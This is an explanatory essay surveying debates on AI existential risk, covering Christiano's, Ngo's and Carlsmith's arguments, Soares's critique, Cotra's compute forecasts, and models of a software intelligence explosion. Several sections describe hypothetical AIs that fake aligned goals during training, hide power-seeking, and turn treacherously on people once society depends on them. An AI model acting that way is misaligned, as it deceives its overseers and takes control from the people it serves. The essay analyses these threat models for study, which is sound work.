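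The second way involves AIs that seek influence, either for its own sake or to achieve some other goal. Developers train AI by keeping whatever scores well. An influence-seeking system would also score well, because that gets it used, so developers can't tell it apart from a system with the intended goal by looking at scores. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, which suggests that such systems could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to fake them. He found it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

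These systems would behave well while society could still recover from a general failure of its automation. Once society depended on them too heavily to recover, they would have more to gain from holding on to influence after a collapse than from cooperating. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might cause a few of them to fail or defect, and the disruption would lead others to do the same. Christiano called this "going out with a bang" and the first scenario "going out with a whimper".

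The "bang" in Christiano's account is a treacherous turn spread across many systems. It could be over in days even if AI had improved smoothly for decades, because what the AIs stand to gain changes abruptly. He therefore kept the sudden ending of the intelligence-explosion story but dropped the jump in ability that was supposed to cause it.

Ngo questioned this part in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He pointed out that the AIs with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another. By analogy, he said, every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders had seized power for themselves without much coordination. The warlord example shows that such a collapse is possible, but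 not how likely it would be among AIs.

Christiano treated fast takeoff as a risk factor and wrote that he was scared even if the world had several years. In the comments, he still seemed to expect an intelligence explosion. He told Carl Shulman, another researcher, that AI capable of causing a catastrophe would probably arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of explosive progress. He thought machines might then take over by force, perhaps a year after people lost the ability to steer events. He considered a surprise takeover by one system unlikely and thought the danger did not require an explosion. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

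### Hanson's child king

In 2008 Hanson had used the history of economic growth to argue against foom. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he answered Christiano with economic research on what happens when people rely on agents with different interests. He thought Christiano's scenarios did not fit its findings. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious, he wrote, that the child does worse on average by choosing a smarter agent.

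Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), thought the important question was whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. He argued that this was very different from the economic question Hanson had raised, and that nobody could count on institutions to do this. Institutions sometimes fail to protect child rulers from human agents too. Edward V of England inherited the throne in 1483 at age twelve, and within three months the uncle who was supposed to protect him had taken it.

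A commenter under *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* did not dispute Hanson's summary of the research but thought he had focused on AI agents' average behavior. An average can hide a serious danger. Suppose 99 out of 100 agents increase the child's fortune by 10% and the other one steals all of it. Hiring an agent still raises the fortune by about 9% on average. But if the child hires 50 agents in succession, the chance that one of them steals everything is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

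Hanson also doubted that the problem was urgent. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* (September 2019), he said he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He was sceptical that people had to coordinate on anything big in advance, and thought those who worked on the problem later would benefit from knowing more. His reply to Christiano therefore depended a lot on whether people would notice and correct AI failures in time, a question to which Carlsmith later devoted a chapter.

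### Ngo's argument from first principles

Garfinkel had complained that many of the newer arguments amounted to a couple of blog posts. Ngo similarly thought that the recent arguments were scattered and brief, and that the early ones were less relevant to modern machine learning. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he therefore tried to make the most compelling case for AI risk he could. He had planned to summarise other people's views, but the report came to represent his own.

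His argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will probably conflict with humanity's; and, as a result, the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. None of the premises includes a timeline.

For the first premise, Ngo defined intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He contrasted agents optimised separately for each task with agents that can understand new tasks with little or no specific training. He described three ways in which AI could go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it: many copies of an AI could work together, AIs could learn from one another as people do through culture, or they could improve the processes that train them, which Ngo called "recursive improvement". Even if recursive improvement turned out to be weak,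 the other two could still make the first premise true.

Improving a training process is also slower than the self-editing in the classic story, because someone still has to run the training. An AI that thinks of a better training method may need months and many chips to produce a better AI with it.

The third premise can hold even if developers ask for the right thing. Ngo argued that a good reward function is not enough, because an AI can learn motives other than the ones its rewards were meant to teach. Garfinkel had wanted someone to examine this problem, known as mesa-optimisation, more carefully.

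Takeoff speed enters the argument only at the fourth premise. Ngo thought one AGI might seize control through technological breakthroughs, as in the older story, or several misaligned AGIs might gain influence until together they were more powerful than humans and aligned AIs. He named four things that would affect the outcome: the speed of AI development, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, limits on deployment, and political and economic coordination. A fast takeoff would therefore make it harder to keep control. Ngo considered an explosion possible, but his argument doesn't depend on one, or on a minimum speed, a jump or a single self-improving system.

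Without an intelligence explosion, the argument depends more on its claims about AIs' goals, because AIs with good goals might restrain the others. Ngo's case is therefore much stronger if misalignment is widespread, or if people can't tell which AIs are misaligned.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, set out to state a complete argument for catastrophe by 2070 and estimate how likely each part was. He considered Ngo's report the existing analysis closest to his own.

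He thought the case for worrying had changed less than Adamczewski and Garfinkel suggested. For him, the main idea had always been that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if they had the wrong objectives, might have reasons to disempower people. He had never considered a sudden or concentrated takeoff essential. That may well describe his own reasons, but it doesn't answer Adamczewski's point that several steps in Bostrom's published argument had relied on a jump in capabilities.

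Carlsmith's argument is about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, they don't have to be better than humans at everything that matters. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith contrasted them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

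Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
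| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because companies might be able to do most jobs with collections of specialised systems, as Drexler had suggested. He gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because a system with imperfect goals can be safe in practice if it avoids seeking power in the situations it meets. Its owners may be able to limit those situations and its abilities.

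The damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought people would probably see many smaller failures first and have strong reasons to prevent a larger one. But he expected less careful developers to take risks anyway, which would put pressure on the others. To show why, he imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can design vaccines and win elections, but would seize power if it got them more food. Even if everyone knew the danger, someone with a pandemic to stop or a rival to beat would be tempted to use them.

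Carlsmith described his estimates as unstable. His result varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood and whichever considerations were on his mind, and between about 1% and 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. The structure of his argument has been useful even to people who don't share his numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, has a table matching its own claims to his premises.

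### Takeoff speed as a factor

Carlsmith distinguished five possibilities: a fast takeoff, a break from past trends, a lead by one actor, explosive AI-driven feedback, and a single AI improving itself. He thought each could make an important difference, but that serious risks could arise without any of them, and his argument assumed none. He left open how plausible it was that automated AI research would cause a very rapid rise in AI capabilities.

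In Carlsmith's report, takeoff speed mostly affects premises 4 and 5. A faster takeoff leaves people less time to learn from early failures and makes a lead of a few months more valuable. Carlsmith gave premise 5 a probability of only 40%, partly because he didn't think a trillion dollars of damage had to end in a complete loss of control, especially in a slow takeoff.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a fast takeoff, and premises 4 and 5 have probabilities of 85% and 70% in a fast takeoff but 55% and 30% in a slow one. With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, the risk is about 12% in a fast takeoff and 3% in a slow one, for an overall risk of 5.4%. Someone who learned that takeoff would be slow should then become less worried, but more than half of the original risk would remain.

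Carlsmith was less confident than Garfinkel that gradual progress would give people enough warning. They might notice a problem but be unable to solve it, or might only teach AIs to hide it. Carlsmith added that an AI may learn that power is useful at about the same time as it learns not to get caught seeking it, so the period of obvious misbehaviour could be short even if AI in general improves slowly. Some developers might also go ahead despite the warnings, as countries had done with climate change.

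He did not think failure was inevitable, since nuclear accidents had led some countries to cut back on nuclear power and people had mostly avoided human cloning. A frightening enough AI accident might likewise lead to bans that would otherwise be politically impossible. But he also thought people could lose power to AI even if no single AI got ahead of the others. No single human or institution rules the world, he noted, yet chimpanzees are still at people's mercy. If nearly all of the most capable AIs sought power in unintended ways and also drove most economic growth, people would be in a weak position whatever kind of takeoff had come before.

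### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, thought Carlsmith's report was well reasoned but its estimate far too low. His review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), includes Carlsmith's replies. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version of the argument: APS systems become possible by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy, and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's probabilities for these steps were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. They disagreed much more about the last two steps than about the first.

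Soares expected the last stage of AI development to be chaotic. In one of his examples, an AI draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans disappear from their tests, even though safety researchers warn that this only hides the problem. Carlsmith thought the head of an AI company would react much more strongly to such a plan, though he was less sure about subtler misbehaviour. He also expected years of work with AIs advanced enough that people could learn something about the real problem from them.

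They also disagreed about large accidents. Carlsmith imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before humans regained control by shutting down the internet. He thought this could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb other countries' computing centres. Soares accepted that such an accident might change people's attitudes, but he didn't expect one. He argued that an AI that can do trillions of dollars of damage is probably close to being able to kill everyone, so AI could go from the first ability to the second over a weekend. He also thought people would waste most of the warnings they did get, as he believed they had wasted the coronavirus's warning about pandemics, even though he put its damage at $10 trillion.

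Takeoff speed matters more in this argument than in Carlsmith's report, but not because of recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith asked Soares about self-improvement. According to a summary by Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger, Soares replied that once an AI had escaped control, self-improvement could make it more dangerous surprisingly quickly. But he didn't rely on AI speeding up AI research before then. Such a speedup might determine whether the final stage lasted three months or three years, and he thought people's chances depended much more on how well they had prepared. In his wider scenario, one AI still gains enough power to kill everyone, so he kept more of the old story than Carlsmith did.

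### Does multiplying the steps make the risk look too small?

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, the answer then tends towards

1/2ⁿ

which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from this "multi-stage fallacy".

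Multiplying the probabilities is correct, but people find it hard to choose the later ones, which should assume that the earlier claims are true. Suppose three claims each look 50% likely. If they are unrelated, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are true. If one underlying fact makes them all true or all false, the second and third are certain once the first is true, so the right calculation is 50% × 100% × 100%, or 50%. Someone who overlooks this connection might use 50% for all three and get an answer that is four times too low.

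Carlsmith had already warned about this problem in the report, and had tried to reduce it with the shorter version. He had also reversed the premises, so that they described how people might survive, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this didn't help, because any one of the reversed premises would still be enough for survival. He suggested an argument in which survival needs several things at once: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity would have a 22.5% chance of surviving.

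Carlsmith found this helpful but didn't accept that survival needs all three. For example, people might manage with less than 20 years. He also argued that some events do require several separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The right number of steps depends on the subject, and he thought three was close to the minimum for AI risk. He didn't think his premises left out most of the ways AI could take power, since almost any such story includes dangerous AI, a hard alignment problem and a failure to regain control.

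He agreed that some underlying fact might make several premises more likely at once. His candidates were a fast or concentrated takeoff, a generally incompetent response by the world, and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". Takeoff speed could therefore matter more than its effect on any single premise suggests. In the invented example above, a fast takeoff made premises 4 and 5 only moderately more likely but nearly quadrupled the risk.

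But the number of steps cannot explain most of the disagreement. When Soares quickly estimated all six premises, he got 69% instead of 77%, a drop in the direction he had predicted but much smaller than the gap between him and Carlsmith. They differed most on premise 3, where he gave 90% to Carlsmith's 40%, and premise 5, where he gave 95% to Carlsmith's 40%. One reader of the exchange thought much of the wider disagreement about AI risk came from different views on how likely training is to produce AIs with the wrong goals, and wished the two had argued about that for longer. Another thought the more important question was whether people could coordinate.

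In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his estimate to above 10%, without giving reasons. Earlier dates for advanced AI are probably not the whole explanation, because even if premise 1 were certain, his estimate would be only 7.9% with his other numbers unchanged. In his replies to Soares, he had already said he was considering changing premise 5, because AI that does a trillion dollars of damage might often go on to take over. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% and leaving the others alone would have doubled his estimate to 10.3%.

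## Cotra's biological anchors and compute-based models of takeoff

Carlsmith needed a date for his first premise, and the most detailed forecast available to him came from Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) explains that the foundation, which probably held most of the money in AI safety, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra released a draft of more than 200 pages with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key charts on social media. One reader compared her framework's role in AI forecasting to that of climate models in forecasting climate change.

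Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and in what year some project would be able to afford it. She assumed that it would be one large model trained roughly as models were in 2020.

### How much computation?

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six estimates, the "biological anchors", of the computation needed to produce something like it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary written with Cotra's feedback, gives the median for each anchor and the weight she put on it.

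| Anchor | What it assumes training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model that computes as fast as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
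| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that waits weeks or years for feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the activity of animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

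For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm on average. For the lifetime anchor, her first figure was about 10²⁷. She thought this was too low because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's, and because it implied a good chance that DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had already used enough computation to be transformative.

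The three neural network anchors carried most of the weight. They differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, but a model that runs a company might have to wait months. The calculation is

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example

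In rounded figures that Yudkowsky later quoted, a brain-sized network performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹³ examples. If the horizon, meaning the time each example takes, is about a day, or 10⁵ seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 10⁵ = 10³⁴ FLOP, close to the median for the medium horizon. Cotra considered the horizon, which could range from one second to 30 years, her largest source of uncertainty.

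### When could somebody pay for it?

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

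Each year after 2025, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation, each operation achieves about 1.3 times as much, and the largest project spends about 1.4 times as much. Together these amount to about 2.5-fold growth a year. The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, a gap that takes 29 years to close at this rate, so a transformative model becomes affordable in 2049. Cotra's own model combined all the anchors and let the trends change over time, but its median was nearly the same, at 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

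Cotra thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when a shortage of data, testing or regulatory approval could delay a project even if it had enough chips. She thought it underestimated the chance by late in the century, since people would probably have found a completely different route by then.

In a forecast of this kind, people reach transformative AI by buying more computing power, and a clever idea counts only as a multiplier on that power. With 2.5-fold growth a year, a company that secretly found a method ten times as efficient would be about two and a half years ahead of everyone else. To get ten years ahead, it would need a method almost 10,000 times as efficient. The main study Cotra used on algorithms found that seven years of public research had cut the computation needed to train a model for one image-recognition task by a factor of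 44. So a secret insight could still give someone a useful lead, but hardly the kind that Yudkowsky's early scenarios required.

Cotra built this into the framework as an assumption, though, so her results aren't evidence for it. Someone who thinks 2020 methods could never produce transformative AI, however much computing power they got, will think the missing idea matters more than any multiplier. She did distinguish steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, but breakthroughs are much harder to graph.

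In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. One reason she gave in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was that she now pictured a lower bar for transformative AI, since AI that could automate AI research might soon gain the remaining abilities. Recursive self-improvement, which the 2020 model did not include, had therefore begun to affect her timelines.

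### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky (2021) thought nobody should use Cotra's model. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents his case as an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's critique of Cotra's report started with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain does about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, close to his forecast, but strong AI did not arrive. In about 2006, somebody on the internet tried to correct Moravec's method by estimating how much computation evolution had used to design the brain, got roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as another correction to a method that he thought could not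 be fixed.

In Yudkowsky's view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. The brain shows how much computation one product of evolution uses, but Yudkowsky argued that engineers will use computation very differently. He compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AIs use computation, so the same mistake seems reasonable there.

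Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky didn't think a steady rate of improvement could represent how research works. He applied that assumption to the past. If better algorithms only halve the required computing power every two or three years, then people could have matched GPT-2 using 2017 methods and twice the computing power, and built a professional-level Go program using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo. But in 2006 hardly anyone could train a network more than a few layers deep, and more computing power would not have helped much. He argued that there would be time for several more changes of that size by 2050, though he did not claim to know when they would come.

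Yudkowsky also suspected that brute force would fail. He expected GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level that GPT-4 would reach. He mocked the forecast date too, citing "Platt's law", the joke that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. He refused to give a median of his own but conceded that he acted as if it were well before 2050.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent raised a real difficulty for his argument. If researchers will surely find methods that need less compute, Cotra's date is too late, but if her method might never work, her date could equally be too early. Yudkowsky accepted some of this and restated his position as two separate claims, that biological estimates provide almost no information about timing, and that he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

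### An upper bound or a forecast?

Holden Karnofsky responded about three weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), arguing that Yudkowsky had mistaken a rough upper bound for a prediction about how people would build AI. Cotra had written that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly take either that route or a cheaper one. She had also said that a new paradigm would make AI come earlier than the model implies. She still used 2050 as a central estimate because she thought other considerations, such as the burden of proof on anyone who predicts something so dramatic, favored a later date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him.

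Karnofsky wasn't much impressed by Platt's law. The historical forecasts did not fit it closely, and people who had studied the report had come away with quite different estimates, from 15 years or less to his own 40. He also thought Moravec had done rather well in predicting in 1988 that strong AI would come between 2010 and 2020. If it came by 2060, that forecast would be much closer to the truth than the view of the many people who felt strong AI was nowhere near and ignored it.

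The bound holds only if the expensive route would eventually work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT-3's design, with vast computing power and decades of further ideas, probably would. He added that deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for almost ten years, so he wouldn't bet on another paradigm replacing it by 2040. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also argued for centring forecasts on computing power because it had grown by many orders of magnitude over AI's history, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few.

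### Where the forecast went wrong

By 2026 a median of 2050 looked far too late to most people in the debate. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) looked for the mistake using John Crox's 2025 comparison of forecasts and data. Cotra had been close about spending and chip prices, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she was badly wrong about algorithms, which she had expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They became three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that she and Davidson had expected for this period.

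Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The image-recognition study suggested that the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow one with a clear score. Later research found that the rate of progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that progress is fastest on hard tasks where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements, which include tasks at the frontier of AI.

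In the simple calculation above, 10.7-fold growth a year cuts the time needed to cover the 11.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor from 29 years to 11, moving the date from 2049 to 2031. The choice of anchor matters much less, although people had argued about it far more. At this growth rate, moving from the medium to the long horizon would add only about two and a half years. nostalgebraist had objected early on that such a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers, but he was mainly thinking of the future of computer chips and mentioned algorithms only briefly.

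Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late and that nobody should trust a smooth rate of algorithmic progress taken from one study. He had also expected a new paradigm to disrupt the calculation, but Alexander thought none had. The nearest candidate came around 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering, but Alexander didn't consider that change big enough to count. Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would stop improving near GPT-4 is harder to judge. Models have improved far beyond GPT-4, but developers changed the training as well as the size, so nobody has run the experiment he described.

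Yudkowsky has not softened his view of the report. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy and its allies had promoted bad timelines at the expense of saner ones, and that these timelines had controlled funding. He asked readers to check the claim before he relied on it.

### Davidson puts the feedback back in

Cotra's model stops when transformative AI becomes affordable, and it leaves out any help AI might give with the research leading up to that point. This omission is odd because Karnofsky's plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), defines the goal as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. AI approaching that level would presumably already be helping with AI research.

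Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's framework to include AI's help with AI research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year. AI at the 20% threshold could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, so takeoff by this definition starts when AI is already very important.

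The first number he needed was the distance. He guessed that training AI for all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI for 20% of them, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. The other number was the speed, which depends on

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Since these multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson then estimated the length of takeoff several times, adding more to the model at each step:

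| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Steady human investment, with no help from AI | 8 |
| A more careful treatment of human investment and its bottlenecks, still with no help from AI | 12 |
| The same, with AI automating more and more research and other work | 5 |
| Median of many runs with different assumptions | 3 |

Feedback accounts for the drop from 12 years to 5. As AI takes over more tasks, software and chips improve faster, the economy grows faster, and companies can spend more on the next training run. Davidson's median is even shorter, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than most other work.

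In the middle 80% of runs, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and about 12 years. Davidson's personal range was wider, from about four months to 20 years, also with a median of three years. He gave a 3% chance to a takeoff of about five weeks or less. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year of full automation, because software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year and AI would multiply the research effort at least tenfold.

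Recursive self-improvement therefore came back as a number in an economic model, and no longer required a machine that rewrites its own code. Adding more chips could also produce a very fast takeoff. In many of the model's runs where takeoff took less than a year, getting from 20% to 100% needed only a little more computing power, and companies had been using a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross most of the gap just by putting more chips into one training run.

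Davidson assumed that ability rises continuously with research and computing power, so his model can't rule out jumps, and he widened his personal range partly for this reason. He also left out the delays between training an AI and deploying it, which would slow takeoff. Using Cotra's distribution for the computation needed, he got a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than hers. According to Alexander, Crox later reran the model with measured growth rates and got 2030.

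### Software that improves software

Part of the feedback loop in Davidson's model runs through hardware, which is slow to improve. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but manufacturing it could still require building a new factory. Better software can run on the chips a company already owns. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether software improvements alone could drive an explosion once AI could do all AI research.

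The answer depends mostly on one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 1, efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If *r* is 0.5, it takes two doublings of research to double efficiency once, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of software requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of software therefore takes

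2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. When *r* is above 1, this is less than 1, and progress keeps accelerating. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. At exactly 1, it is Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance.

The table starts with an assumed doubling time of one month, which is roughly what a tenfold increase in research effort would produce if software had been doubling every year.

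| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

An intelligence explosion in the strict sense requires *r* to be above 1, but the change at that threshold is less abrupt than Yudkowsky's reactor analogy suggests. With *r* at 0.8, software still improves a thousandfold in about two years, compared with ten years for human researchers at the old pace. Each doubling takes a little longer than the one before, but people living through it would probably not care. With *r* at 0.4, however, the process soon stalls.

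Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* was probably above 1, because software seemed to have improved faster than research effort had grown. The evidence is thin and varies by field. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The ends of that range are the first and last rows of the table, where progress either stalls or produces a thousandfold gain within a few months. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress at recent rates into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

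A software explosion would also revive some of the older worry about one project getting far ahead. An explosion that needs new chips depends on factories and suppliers that serve many customers, but one that needs only software could happen inside a single company, without outsiders seeing much of it. If *r* were 1.2 and two companies followed the same path six months apart, the leader's software would be nearly 600 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower started. If *r* were 0.8, it would be about 20 times as efficient. The leader might not be able to turn that advantage into control of anything else, and the follower could steal the software. But a lead of a few months would still matter much more than it does in Christiano's examples of ordinary technology.

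### Does research run out of computing power?

The main objection is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a company has a million brilliant AI researchers but the same data centre as before, most of them may be waiting to use it.

The estimate of *r* depends on what counts as research effort. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If only researchers count, and their number grows by 50% a year, effort doubles about 0.6 times a year and *r* is 2.7. If the real input is computing power for experiments, and it grows 3.6-fold a year, as training compute has, effort doubles about 1.85 times a year and *r* is 0.86. (The 50% is invented, and computing power for experiments may not grow at the same rate as training compute.) The same record of progress therefore fits an explosion if researchers drove it and a slowdown if computing power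 did.

Even a high *r* wouldn't help much if labour could not replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If researchers and chips start out equally important, and the number of AI researchers then grows without limit while the number of chips stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.5 means research can never go more than twice as fast. With an elasticity of 0.8 the limit is 16 times, and above 1 there is no limit.

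Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, computing power and labour could replace each other quite easily. When they accounted for frontier experiments getting bigger as the models do, they found almost the opposite, and data from four companies over ten years is too limited to settle the matter.

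Eth and Davidson accepted that limited computing power and the months it takes to train each new model would slow progress. They thought AI researchers could get around some of this by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps as long as small experiments give reliable information about large models. If the important discoveries show up only at full scale, as some of the sudden skills in earlier language models did, researchers will still have to wait for time in the data centre.

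### The evidence in September 2026

For most of this debate, nobody could check how much AI was speeding up AI research. By 2026 companies were trying to measure it, and the results so far suggest a real but moderate effect. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that month that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

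Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development may make this seem more surprising than it is. In the simple model from the discussion of Garfinkel, where AI does its share instantly, automating 26% of the work makes research only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could well be smaller, because leading work is a weaker standard than doing it alone and instantly.

Outside checks also found that AI was much better at some parts of research than at others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher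 a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

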